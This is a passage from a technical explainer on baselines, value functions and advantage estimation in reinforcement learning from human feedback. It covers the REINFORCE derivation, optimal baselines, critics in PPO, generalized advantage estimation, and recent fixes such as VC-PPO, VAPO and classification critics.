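# Estimating Baselines and Advantages in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

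## What a baseline does in training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. The model answers a prompt, the answer receives a numerical reward, and an update makes that answer more or less probable. The raw reward is a poor guide to the size of the update and even to its direction. A reward of 7 should make an answer more probable if the model usually gets 4 on that prompt, but less probable if it usually gets 9. Nearly all such training therefore subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the model would typically get on that prompt, and bases the update on the difference, called the advantage.

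Subtracting a baseline changes how noisy each training step is, without changing the average direction of training, provided the baseline meets one condition. Each sample requires generating a full response, sometimes thousands of words long, so a noisier step means either a larger computing bill or a less reliable update.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and it is treated as a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt $x$, the policy produces the response $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's adjustable parameters.

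Before the loop can start, developers need something that scores responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, since comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. A network called the reward model then learns to give each response a number $r(x,y)$, such that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

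$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (Only differences between rewards enter this formula, so their zero point is arbitrary.) OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods ChatGPT inherited, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

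One training step then goes like this. The system draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, and the policy writes one or more responses to each, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The reward model scores every finished response. A frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, computes how probable the same text would have been under the old parameters, and the system charges a penalty for the difference. The quantity that training tries to raise is the reward after this charge:

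$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm's average over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which gives the KL penalty its name, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy can drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters, commonly with one to four gradient steps per batch, and the adjusted policy generates the next batch.

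In RLHF, the reward usually comes once, at the end of the response. Some implementations spread the KL penalty over the tokens, but the score itself covers the whole response. Classical reinforcement learning often gives a reward for each action and discounts later rewards. Lambert notes that RLHF implementations usually treat the complete response as a single action and do not discount. A single score therefore applies to hundreds or thousands of tokens, most of which had little effect on it.

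Many developers now run the same loop but replace the reward model with a program that returns 1 if a mathematical answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Much of the recent evidence on baselines comes from this setting. The algebra below holds for both kinds of reward, but results measured with such a program may not carry over to human preferences.

### The policy gradient, with and without a baseline

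Training should raise the expected reward. For a single prompt (averaging over prompts comes afterwards and changes nothing) that is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

Nobody can evaluate this sum, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. But its gradient has a form that a handful of samples can estimate. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

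The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the score function of the response $y$. It points in the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of $y$ fastest. The REINFORCE estimator is the average, over sampled responses, of the score function multiplied by the reward.

Now subtract a baseline $b(x)$ from the reward. The change to the expected gradient is the term

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] = b(x) \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

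Probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so no update can make every response more probable at once, and the same constant in front of every score function averages out to nothing. (The identity also disposes of a loose end. $R$ itself contains $\theta$ through the KL penalty, and differentiating that part leaves an extra $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, which is zero for the same reason.)

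The proof requires that $b$ not depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from, because otherwise $b$ cannot move outside the sum. If the baseline were the response's own reward, for example, the difference would always be zero and the policy would never change. The baseline can depend on almost anything else, including the prompt, the rewards of other responses, earlier training steps or the output of a separate network. Even a very inaccurate baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

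The argument also applies to each token separately. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient splits into a sum over tokens, and each token may have its own baseline. That baseline can depend on the prompt and everything written before the token, but not on the token itself or what follows.

A legitimate baseline changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its bias. Bias is the systematic error of an estimate, the gap between its average over many repetitions and the true quantity. Variance is its random scatter from sample to sample. A gradient has one component per model parameter, and its variance is usually defined as the sum of the variances of those components. Averaging $N$ independent samples divides the variance by $N$, so a baseline that halves the variance has the same effect on it as doubling the batch size.

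### Value and advantage

The obvious candidate for "what the model would have earned anyway" is the expected reward of the current policy on the prompt. This is the value function:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)], \qquad A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x).$$

With this baseline, the difference $A$ is the advantage in the strict sense, which is how much higher the response's reward is than the policy's average on that prompt. Advantages therefore average zero. As the policy improves, $V$ rises, so a response with an unchanged reward can go from a positive advantage to a negative one.

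The value function extends to partial responses. Write $V(x, y_{<t})$ for the expected final reward once the tokens before position $t$ are on the page. If the reward comes only at the end, the advantage of a single token is the change that it makes to this expectation,

$$A_t = V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of finishing a proof correctly, then writes a wrong sign, and the chance falls to 20%. The wrong sign has an advantage of $-0.4$, regardless of the advantages of the tokens around it. The sum of the token advantages telescopes to $R(x,y) - V(x)$, the advantage of the whole response. A method that estimates only the prompt's value has to assign this total to every token. Estimating the value at each position lets a method assign credit more precisely, which is the main reason to train a value network.

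*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, explains that the value function is a popular baseline because values and rewards are correlated and similar in size, which keeps the multiplier in front of the score function small. This reason is sensible, but it doesn't show that the value function is the best baseline, and in general it isn't.

### The baseline with the least variance

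Write $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the score function. The variance of the estimate with baseline $b$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2 \|s\|^2\big] - \|\nabla_\theta J\|^2.$$

The last term does not contain $b$, and the first is a quadratic in $b$ with a single minimum. Setting its derivative to zero, as *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) and many others do, gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2 R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}.$$

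The baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate is an average of rewards, like the value function, but it weights each response by the squared length of its score function. Responses with longer score functions would move the parameters further, so a poorly chosen baseline adds the most variance through them.

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the price of missing the optimum. Any other baseline adds exactly

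$$(b - b^*)^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]$$

to the variance. Two consequences follow with a line of algebra each. The gap between the optimum and the value function is $b^* - V = \mathrm{Cov}(\|s\|^2, R)\,/\,\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]$, so the value function is optimal when the squared length of the score function is uncorrelated with the reward, and close to optimal when the correlation is weak. And a baseline beats having none only if it lies nearer to $b^*$ than zero does.

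Practitioners use the value function anyway, mostly because $b^*$ takes too much computation. Its weights require the length of a separate gradient for each response, over billions of parameters, whereas ordinary training computes only the summed gradient of a batch. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) gives this as the reason for using the value function instead, which requires only rewards. Estimating the value function is a standard prediction problem of finding the number that minimises the squared error against the rewards the policy earns. *KL for a KL* (2026), a paper on training one language model to imitate another, also derives the optimal baseline but then uses the plain value function.

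Sources differ on how much is lost by using the value function as the baseline instead of the optimal $b^*$. Lambert lists the exact advantage as the multiplier with the lowest variance possible in theory, but the formula for $b^*$ shows that this is too strong. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) more cautiously says "almost the lowest possible variance". The most direct comparison is in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022), which describes the value baseline as a heuristic with little formal justification and constructs cases where the optimal baseline is better by an arbitrarily large factor, but finds that the value function usually does about as well. Unlike $b^*$, a value function can also stand in for the part of a response's outcome that has not happened yet.

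That conclusion comes from reinforcement learning in general, and long generated texts may be a harder case. Two groups have looked for approximations to $b^*$ for such texts that take little computation. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, assume that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size. The squared length of the score function is then proportional to the number of tokens, so the optimal baseline becomes the mean reward weighted by each response's token count. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 or 0 from a checker, and compared their method with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the plain mean reward of several responses to the same prompt and divides by their standard deviation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, their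 method scored 95.26% and GRPO 95.10%. On the American contest AIME, their method scored 68.50% against 67.96% on the 2024 problems and 50.00% against 50.21% on the 2025 problems. AIME has only thirty problems a year, so gaps of this size could easily be chance. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the new method does not.

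*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. It derives a baseline for each token and approximates the gradient lengths from probabilities that the model already computes. On reasoning tasks, not human preferences, training with this baseline and 4 responses per prompt matched the performance of training with 32, and used over 65% fewer tokens. If that holds up elsewhere, there is more room to improve on the value function for long responses than the older comparisons suggest.

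### Two actions, three baselines

*ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a simple example to show that even the exact value function, used as a baseline, can increase the variance of the gradient estimate. The example also shows how the value function differs from the optimal baseline. A policy chooses between a good action, which earns a reward of 1, and a bad one, which earns 0. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability $p = e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$ of the good action. The score function is $1-p$ for the good action and $-p$ for the bad one, the value function is $p$, and the true gradient is $p(1-p)$.

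Without a baseline, the sampled gradient is $1-p$ after the good action and 0 after the bad one, and its variance is

$$p(1-p)^3.$$

With the exact value as baseline, the sampled gradient is $(1-p)^2$ after the good action and $p^2$ after the bad one, and the variance becomes

$$p(1-p)(1-2p)^2.$$

The optimal baseline is $1-p$. With this baseline, the sampled gradient equals the true gradient, $p(1-p)$, after either action, so its variance is zero.

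| Probability of the good action | True gradient | Variance, no baseline | Variance, value baseline $p$ | Variance, optimal baseline $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.1024 | 0.0576 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.0064 | 0.0576 | 0 |

At $p = 0.2$ the value baseline reduces the variance by 44%, as expected, but at $p = 0.8$ it multiplies the variance by nine. Without a baseline, a policy that is right four times in five receives a fairly steady gradient of 0.2 after each success and zero after each failure. Subtracting 0.8 from the reward shrinks the gradient after a success to 0.04 and raises it after a failure to 0.64. The average is still 0.16, but most of it now comes from the one sample in five that fails. The rarer action already has the larger score function, and the value baseline also gives it the larger multiplier. The value baseline increases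 the variance once $p$ exceeds $2/3$, the point where $p$ and zero are equally far from the optimal baseline, $1-p$.

The example proves that the value baseline is not guaranteed to reduce variance, but it is a weaker warning about practice. Using no baseline does well at $p = 0.8$ only because the rewards happen to be on a scale where the optimal baseline, 0.2, is close to zero. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change which action is better, but it raises the variance without a baseline from 0.0064 to about 16.6, while the variance with the value baseline stays at 0.0576. Reward models have no natural zero, so we can't count on their rewards being on such a favorable scale.

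Pan and colleagues also measured the effect on three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. They gave the models mathematics problems, with rewards from a checker, and estimated the variance of the first policy gradient from 4,096 sampled responses. A learned value baseline reduced the variance by roughly 30% in every size, a useful but modest gain, about the same as from making the batch 1.4 times as large. Their own estimator also subtracts the predicted advantages of individual tokens, with a correction that keeps it unbiased. After training with this estimator, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 53.2% on MATH-500, against 29.5% with no baseline. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference was much smaller, 78.5% against 75.5%.

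### From reinforcement comparison to the optimal baseline

The two-action result is much older than language models. In 1984 Richard Sutton experimented with subtracting a reference reward from the received reward before each update, which he called reinforcement comparison, and suggested the average reward as the natural reference. In 1990 Peter Dayan asked which reference would minimise the variance when there are only two actions. He found that it is a mean with the probabilities swapped, so that each action's reward is weighted by the probability of the other action. With rewards of 1 and 0, this reference is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the action with reward 1. In his experiments it performed better than Sutton's average.

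Williams (1992) generalized the method in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He named the REINFORCE family of algorithms, in which each parameter changes by a learning rate times $(r - b)$ times the score function. He proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward, provided the baseline $b$ is independent of the sampled output. He also covered episodes of many steps with one reward at the end, the setup RLHF later used. He wrote that his analysis offered no basis for preferring one baseline to another, though he noted a general belief that comparison with past rewards helped.

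Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, justified Sutton's intuition for agents that act indefinitely and collect a reward at every step. They showed that the best constant baseline for such agents approaches the long-run average reward as discounting vanishes. In a small three-state system, the best constant rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to almost the full average at 0.99. This is consistent with Dayan's analysis, which concerns actions that earn their reward at once. RLHF does not discount, but the theorem also requires an endless run of steps. A response that is treated as one action and receives a single reward is Dayan's kind of problem, so the theorem does not establish that the average reward is the best baseline for it.

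Three years later, Greensmith and colleagues combined these lines of work. They recognised the baseline as a control variate, a standard statistical method that reduces the noise in an estimate of an unknown average by subtracting a correlated quantity whose average is known. Here that known average is zero, as the proof above shows. They then derived the optimal baseline for the general case, recovered Dayan's formula as a special case, and showed that both the average reward and the true value function can be suboptimal baselines.

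The value is easy to calculate exactly in the two-action case, but for a language model it is an average over more responses than anyone could generate. Every practical method therefore estimates it, and Lambert observes that the algorithms in use differ mainly in how they estimate advantages and how they limit the size of each update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method behind early RLHF, trains a critic, another large network that predicts the value at each token. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out and GRPO have no critic and instead average the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. Other methods use rewards from other prompts or earlier training steps, train only on responses that beat the baseline, or replace the usual gradient estimate with a regression that fits the policy to estimated advantages. Proponents of these methods disagree about how much harm estimation errors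 do when they enter the policy update, and about what happens when the human feedback behind the reward is inconsistent or wrong. They also disagree about how to correct for responses generated by an older or different policy, and about whether a critic is useful enough to justify the memory and computation it needs.

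## Learning a value function to serve as the baseline

In methods such as PPO, a network called the critic predicts the value at each token. Because the critic learns from the rewards on all prompts, it can provide a baseline for a prompt that has only one response, whereas averaging the rewards of other responses requires at least two responses to each prompt. With a critic, developers who generate a fixed number of responses can therefore use a different prompt for each one.

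The stronger argument for a critic is that it can assign credit to single tokens. *Start Classifying* (2026), a study of how best to train critics, includes an example from a competition problem about number bases, where the answer is 70, the sum of the two valid bases, 21 and 49. One sampled response set the problem up correctly but then considered too few cases, missed base 21 and answered 49. The critic's predictions stayed moderate during the set-up and fell sharply when the response settled on the incomplete list of cases. A single baseline for the whole response would have penalised the correct set-up as much as the mistake. The example shows what a good critic should do, but the researchers picked it, so it is little evidence of how often critics work this well.

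Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) add, in their paper on ByteDance's training system *VAPO*, that a good critic's estimates have lower variance and generalize across samples. They conclude that methods with a critic have a higher performance ceiling than methods without one, provided that developers can solve the problems of training the critic. Most work on critics since 2025 has addressed these problems.

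### The critic in early human-feedback training

OpenAI's early work on human preferences used PPO, and later work often copied its settings. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue texts in a given style and to summarise articles. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used the method to train InstructGPT policies of up to 175 billion parameters.

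PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. For each token it computes the importance ratio $\rho_t$, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. With $\hat A_t$ for the token's estimated advantage, PPO then raises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\big).$$

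With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clipped objective stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that probability has grown by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once it has fallen by 20%. Clipping limits how far each token's probability moves but doesn't correct an advantage with the wrong sign.

The critic is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of a score for every possible next token, so one pass over a response yields a prediction at every position. Ziegler and colleagues let the policy and the critic share a network. Stiennon and colleagues separated them because updates to the critic could otherwise partly destroy the policy's language ability early in training. Their critic was as large as the policy. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter critic for policies of every size, partly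 to save computation and partly because training 175-billion-parameter reward models was too unstable for them to be used to initialize critics.

From 2020 on, OpenAI initialized the critic as a copy of the reward model. This seems sensible because the reward model has already been trained to map a response to a number on the right scale. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, found in preliminary experiments that this worked much better than initializing the critic from the supervised model, judged by the reward the policy reached.

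During training, the critic minimises the squared difference between its predictions and a target. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses the reward the response earned as the target. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) sets out the more general target, which is the critic's old prediction plus the estimated advantage.

PPO implementations usually apply the KL penalty token by token. The reward $r_t$ for token $t$ is then minus that token's share of the penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. The critic must therefore predict the score minus the penalties still to come. Advantage whitening, which subtracts the mean of all advantages in a batch and divides by their standard deviation, changes what the policy receives. *AlpacaFarm* found that whitening within small sub-batches made training unstable, and whitened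 over the whole batch instead. Whitening can cancel an error that is the same for every token, but not one that varies with a token's position.

### From predictions to advantages

Write $V_t$ for the critic's prediction just before token $t$, let $T$ be the last token, and set $V_{T+1} = 0$. The temporal-difference residual of a token is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

the change in the critic's prediction plus any reward that arrives with the token. If the critic were exact, the residual would equal the token's advantage with no noise at all, since adding a token to a text involves no chance beyond the choice of token.

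Real critics are not exact, and Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a way to control how much an estimate relies on them. Their experiments taught simulated robots to walk. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the residuals from the token onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 at each step:

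$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t} \delta_T.$$

(The original formula also contains a discount factor, which language-model training normally sets to 1.) At $\lambda = 0$ only the token's own residual counts. At $\lambda = 1$ each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, and what remains is

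$$\hat A_t = (r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T) - V_t,$$

the reward actually earned from that point, minus the predicted value. The prediction $V_t$ depends only on text written before token $t$, so it is a legitimate baseline however poor the critic is.

For values in between, it helps to leave out the KL penalties and collect terms. If the response earns a single reward $R$ at the end, GAE becomes

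$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t} R \;+\; (1-\lambda) \sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1} V_{t+l} \;-\; V_t.$$

GAE compares $V_t$ with a weighted average of the real outcome $R$ and the critic's later predictions $V_{t+1}, V_{t+2}, \dots$. These later predictions depend on token $t$, so the proof that baselines do not bias the gradient does not cover them. If their errors depend on which token the policy wrote, the gradient is biased.

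In the proof from the previous section, a wrong sign cuts the chance of success from 60% to 20%. Suppose the critic's prediction stays at 0.6 after the wrong sign and drops to 0.2 only some tokens later, when a contradiction appears.

- At $\lambda = 1$, the wrong sign gets an advantage of $+0.4$ if the proof succeeds anyway and $-0.6$ if it fails. That is noisy, but it averages to the correct $-0.4$.
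- At $\lambda = 0$, the wrong sign gets exactly zero, and the token at which the prediction drops takes all the blame.
- At $\lambda = 0.95$, the wrong sign gets an average of about $-0.14$ if the prediction drops 20 tokens later, and about $-0.002$ if it drops 100 tokens later.

Schulman and colleagues considered bias more dangerous than variance. More samples reduce variance, but a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution however many samples there are. They also found that a $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate, so the case for lowering $\lambda$ depends on the critic's accuracy.

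### How far a final reward reaches

Stiennon and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95, and this became the default for language models. At that setting, the final reward reaches a token 100 steps earlier with a weight of

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006.$$

The critic's later predictions make up the other 99.4% of the average. In the Reddit experiments, whose summaries had at most 48 tokens, the reward still had a weight of about 9% at the first token. In a 1,000-token chain of reasoning, that weight is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$.

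Papers often call this the decay of the reward signal, which is a little misleading because nothing would be lost with an accurate critic. Its prediction would change at the token that mattered, and that token's own residual would register the change. But the critic also has to be trained. If its target is its old prediction plus the GAE advantage, the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the critic's own predictions for later tokens. Information from the real reward therefore moves back roughly 20 tokens per update (the sum of the weights is $1/(1-\lambda) = 20$) and picks up the critic's errors on the way.

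### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

These settings failed badly on long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, using a checker that gave a reward of $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a critic copied from a reward model, the outputs became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell too. The reward did not depend on length, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages and found that tokens near the beginning of a response received systematically higher advantages than tokens near the end.

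They traced this pattern to initializing the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model is trained to score only finished responses. Its training doesn't determine its scores for incomplete text, which in practice are low and tend to be lower the earlier the text breaks off. Halfway through a response, a value function should instead equal the average final reward, which may well be high. The copied critic's predictions therefore rise as the response nears completion. Each increase is a positive residual, and GAE adds these residuals together.

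Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, had already published token-by-token scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. For one summary, the score was $-4.87$ after the first token, $-7.04$ after the fifth and $0.65$ at the end-of-text marker. The scores before that marker were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they examined.

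Yuan and colleagues do not explain in detail why high advantages for early tokens should shorten the output. Whitening probably contributes, since it makes positive but below-average advantages negative and so discourages tokens late in long responses. The scores from Huang and colleagues also suggest a more direct mechanism. If the critic values a half-finished answer at $-5$, ending the response there produces a positive residual even when the answer is wrong, because the checker's lowest reward is $-1$.

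Yet Huang and colleagues successfully started their own critics from reward models. With GPT-3.5 as judge, summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. This probably worked for two reasons. Their summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the real reward still had some weight at every token, and the critic had few positions to correct. The reward also came from the same model that the critic copied, so the critic's prediction for a finished response was right from the start. That does not hold with a checker, whose verdict is a different quantity from a reward model's score. The collapse is therefore evidence against starting the critic from a reward model when responses are long and a checker supplies the reward. It is much weaker evidence about short responses trained on human preferences, where *AlpacaFarm* found the same starting point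 helpful.

### Pretraining the critic and separating the lambdas

Yuan and colleagues made two repairs to produce Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). The first is value pretraining, in which a fixed policy generates responses before reinforcement learning begins and the critic trains on their actual rewards, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. The loss fell quickly at first, which the researchers attribute to the critic finding the right range, and then slowly, as it learned which tokens make success more likely. The slow phase mattered for later performance: after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy scored 20.6% on AIME with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect overfitting in the longest run.

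The second fix uses one $\lambda$ for the critic's target and another for the policy's advantages. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic's target is the real outcome at every position, however far from the end. The policy's advantages use a lower $\lambda$ to limit noise. The researchers' explanation is that regression tolerates noisy targets better than a policy gradient tolerates noisy advantages.

With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6% on AIME and VC-PPO 41.9%. Without separate lambdas the score was 29.4%. The policy's own $\lambda$ made a large difference:

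| Policy's lambda (critic's lambda fixed at 1) | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

The last row and the run without separate lambdas have the same scores on AIME and a science benchmark, so they may well be the same run, with $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. In that case, the experiment shows that the policy benefits from a $\lambda$ slightly below 1 once the critic is decent, but it does not measure the effect of setting the critic's $\lambda$ too low.

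Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can use any critic at any $\lambda$ without additional bias. This contradicts Schulman and colleagues' result, which the algebra supports. Yuan and colleagues correctly drop $-V_t$, which depends only on earlier text, but the later predictions $V_{t+1}, V_{t+2}, \dots$ remain in the formula. With a policy $\lambda$ of 0.95, VC-PPO therefore has some bias but less noise, and the table suggests that this trade-off was worthwhile here.

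### VAPO's length-dependent lambda

A fixed $\lambda$ has the same reach of about 20 tokens whether a response has 200 tokens or 20,000. VAPO, from an overlapping team a month later, keeps both repairs and makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the response's length $\ell$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha \ell}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

The reach $1/(1-\lambda)$ is then always 5% of the response, which gives $\lambda = 0.98$ for 1,000 tokens and $0.998$ for 10,000. At any of these lengths, the final reward's weight at the first token is still only about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, so the advantage estimates for early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic. But if the critic's prediction now responds to a mistake hundreds of tokens late, the mistake will still get much of the blame.

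Yue and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model, again with a checker, and removed one component at a time. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem.

| Training set-up | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate lambdas | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent lambda | 45 |
| VAPO without a wider upper clipping limit | 46 |
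| Full VAPO | 60 |

Removing any of the other three components, which do not concern the critic, lowered the score by 5 to 7 points. Without value pretraining, the policy collapsed much as it did under plain PPO, even with every other improvement in place. This is the clearest evidence that the critic's starting point was the main problem. The full system peaked at 60 or 61 in three repeated runs, so the larger gaps in the table are unlikely to be due to chance, although all of them were measured on one model and thirty problems.

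### Training the critic as a classifier

A critic that starts well can still drift during training. *Start Classifying* (August 2026) examines whether squared error is the right loss for the critic. Squared error is sound in principle, because when rewards are 0 or 1, the prediction that minimizes it is the probability of success, which is the value function. The study focuses on how close a real network gets to that function while the policy keeps changing.

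Its alternative divides the range from $-0.1$ to $1.1$ into 101 bins and has the critic output a probability for each bin. The target is a narrow bell curve around the observed return, covering two or three bins, and the loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities, serves as the value prediction. The policy update stays the same. Both critics used $\lambda = 1$, which worked best for the policy in the paper's setting, with responses of at most 3,072 tokens.

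To test the critics, the researchers took partial responses to AIME 2024 problems, at four positions in each response, and had the policy finish each one 256 times. The share of correct completions estimates the true value, accurate to about 3 percentage points. For 7,680 partial responses, this requires almost two million completions, too many for this method to be practical during training. The classification critic's Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 19.4% lower than the squared-error critic's. Most of the difference came from partial responses that would probably fail, where the squared-error critic was too optimistic and had a Brier score of 0.296, compared with 0.121 for the classification critic.

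The advantages differed as well. Late in training, on AIME 2024 problems with mixed results, the averages were:

| Critic's loss | Mean advantage, correct responses | Mean advantage, wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $+0.227$ | $-0.597$ |
| Classification | $+0.458$ | $-0.466$ |

*Start Classifying* treats the near-equal sizes in the second row as a good sign and the lopsided first row as a problem, because the policy gets stronger penalties than rewards. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an exact value function makes advantages average zero, so the two sizes should be equal only if half of the responses are correct. If 70% were correct, the mean penalty should be more than twice the mean reward. The study also claims that whitening leaves the imbalance in place, but subtracting the batch mean makes the ratio depend only on the share of correct responses, whichever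 critic produced the advantages. With half of the batch correct, the first row would become $\pm 0.41$ and the second $\pm 0.46$. The comparison with the 256 continuations is better evidence that the classification critic is more accurate.

The classification critic also improved final performance. On five mathematics competitions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 18.74% with the classification critic and 15.88% with the squared-error critic. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts was 48.06% with the classification critic and 38.48% with squared error. The untrained model had solved 40.74%, so training with the classification critic widened the range of problems the model could solve, while training with squared error slightly narrowed it. The classification critic also raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 15.33% to 17.18%.

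The reason for this gain is less clear. At $\lambda = 1$ a critic's errors cannot bias the gradient, at least on the first step after each batch, so the benefit should come mainly from lower variance. PPO's later steps on the same batch, where clipping applies, may also contribute. Classification alone does not account for the gain. A critic with two classes, success and failure, averaged 15.50%, and one with 101 bins but an unsmoothed target averaged 14.86%. Splitting the target between the two nearest bins gave 17.55%, while a bell curve almost three times as wide as the chosen one gave 16.48%. Much of the improvement therefore depends on a setting that developers would have to retune for each range of rewards. Scores from a reward model have no natural limits, and neither this study nor the two from ByteDance tested its fixes on human preferences.

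A critic makes it possible to train with only one response per prompt, but VAPO and the classification study both used 16. Yue and colleagues found that, with 8,192 responses per batch, using 512 prompts with 16 responses each scored 5 points higher than using 8,192 prompts with one response each. But 16 rewards for the same prompt already provide an estimate of its value, without another network to train. In their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that methods without a critic now dominate practice.

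## Averaging the rewards of other responses to the same prompt

Replacing the critic with an average of sampled rewards saves memory and computation. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to Basics* that PPO can need four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic.

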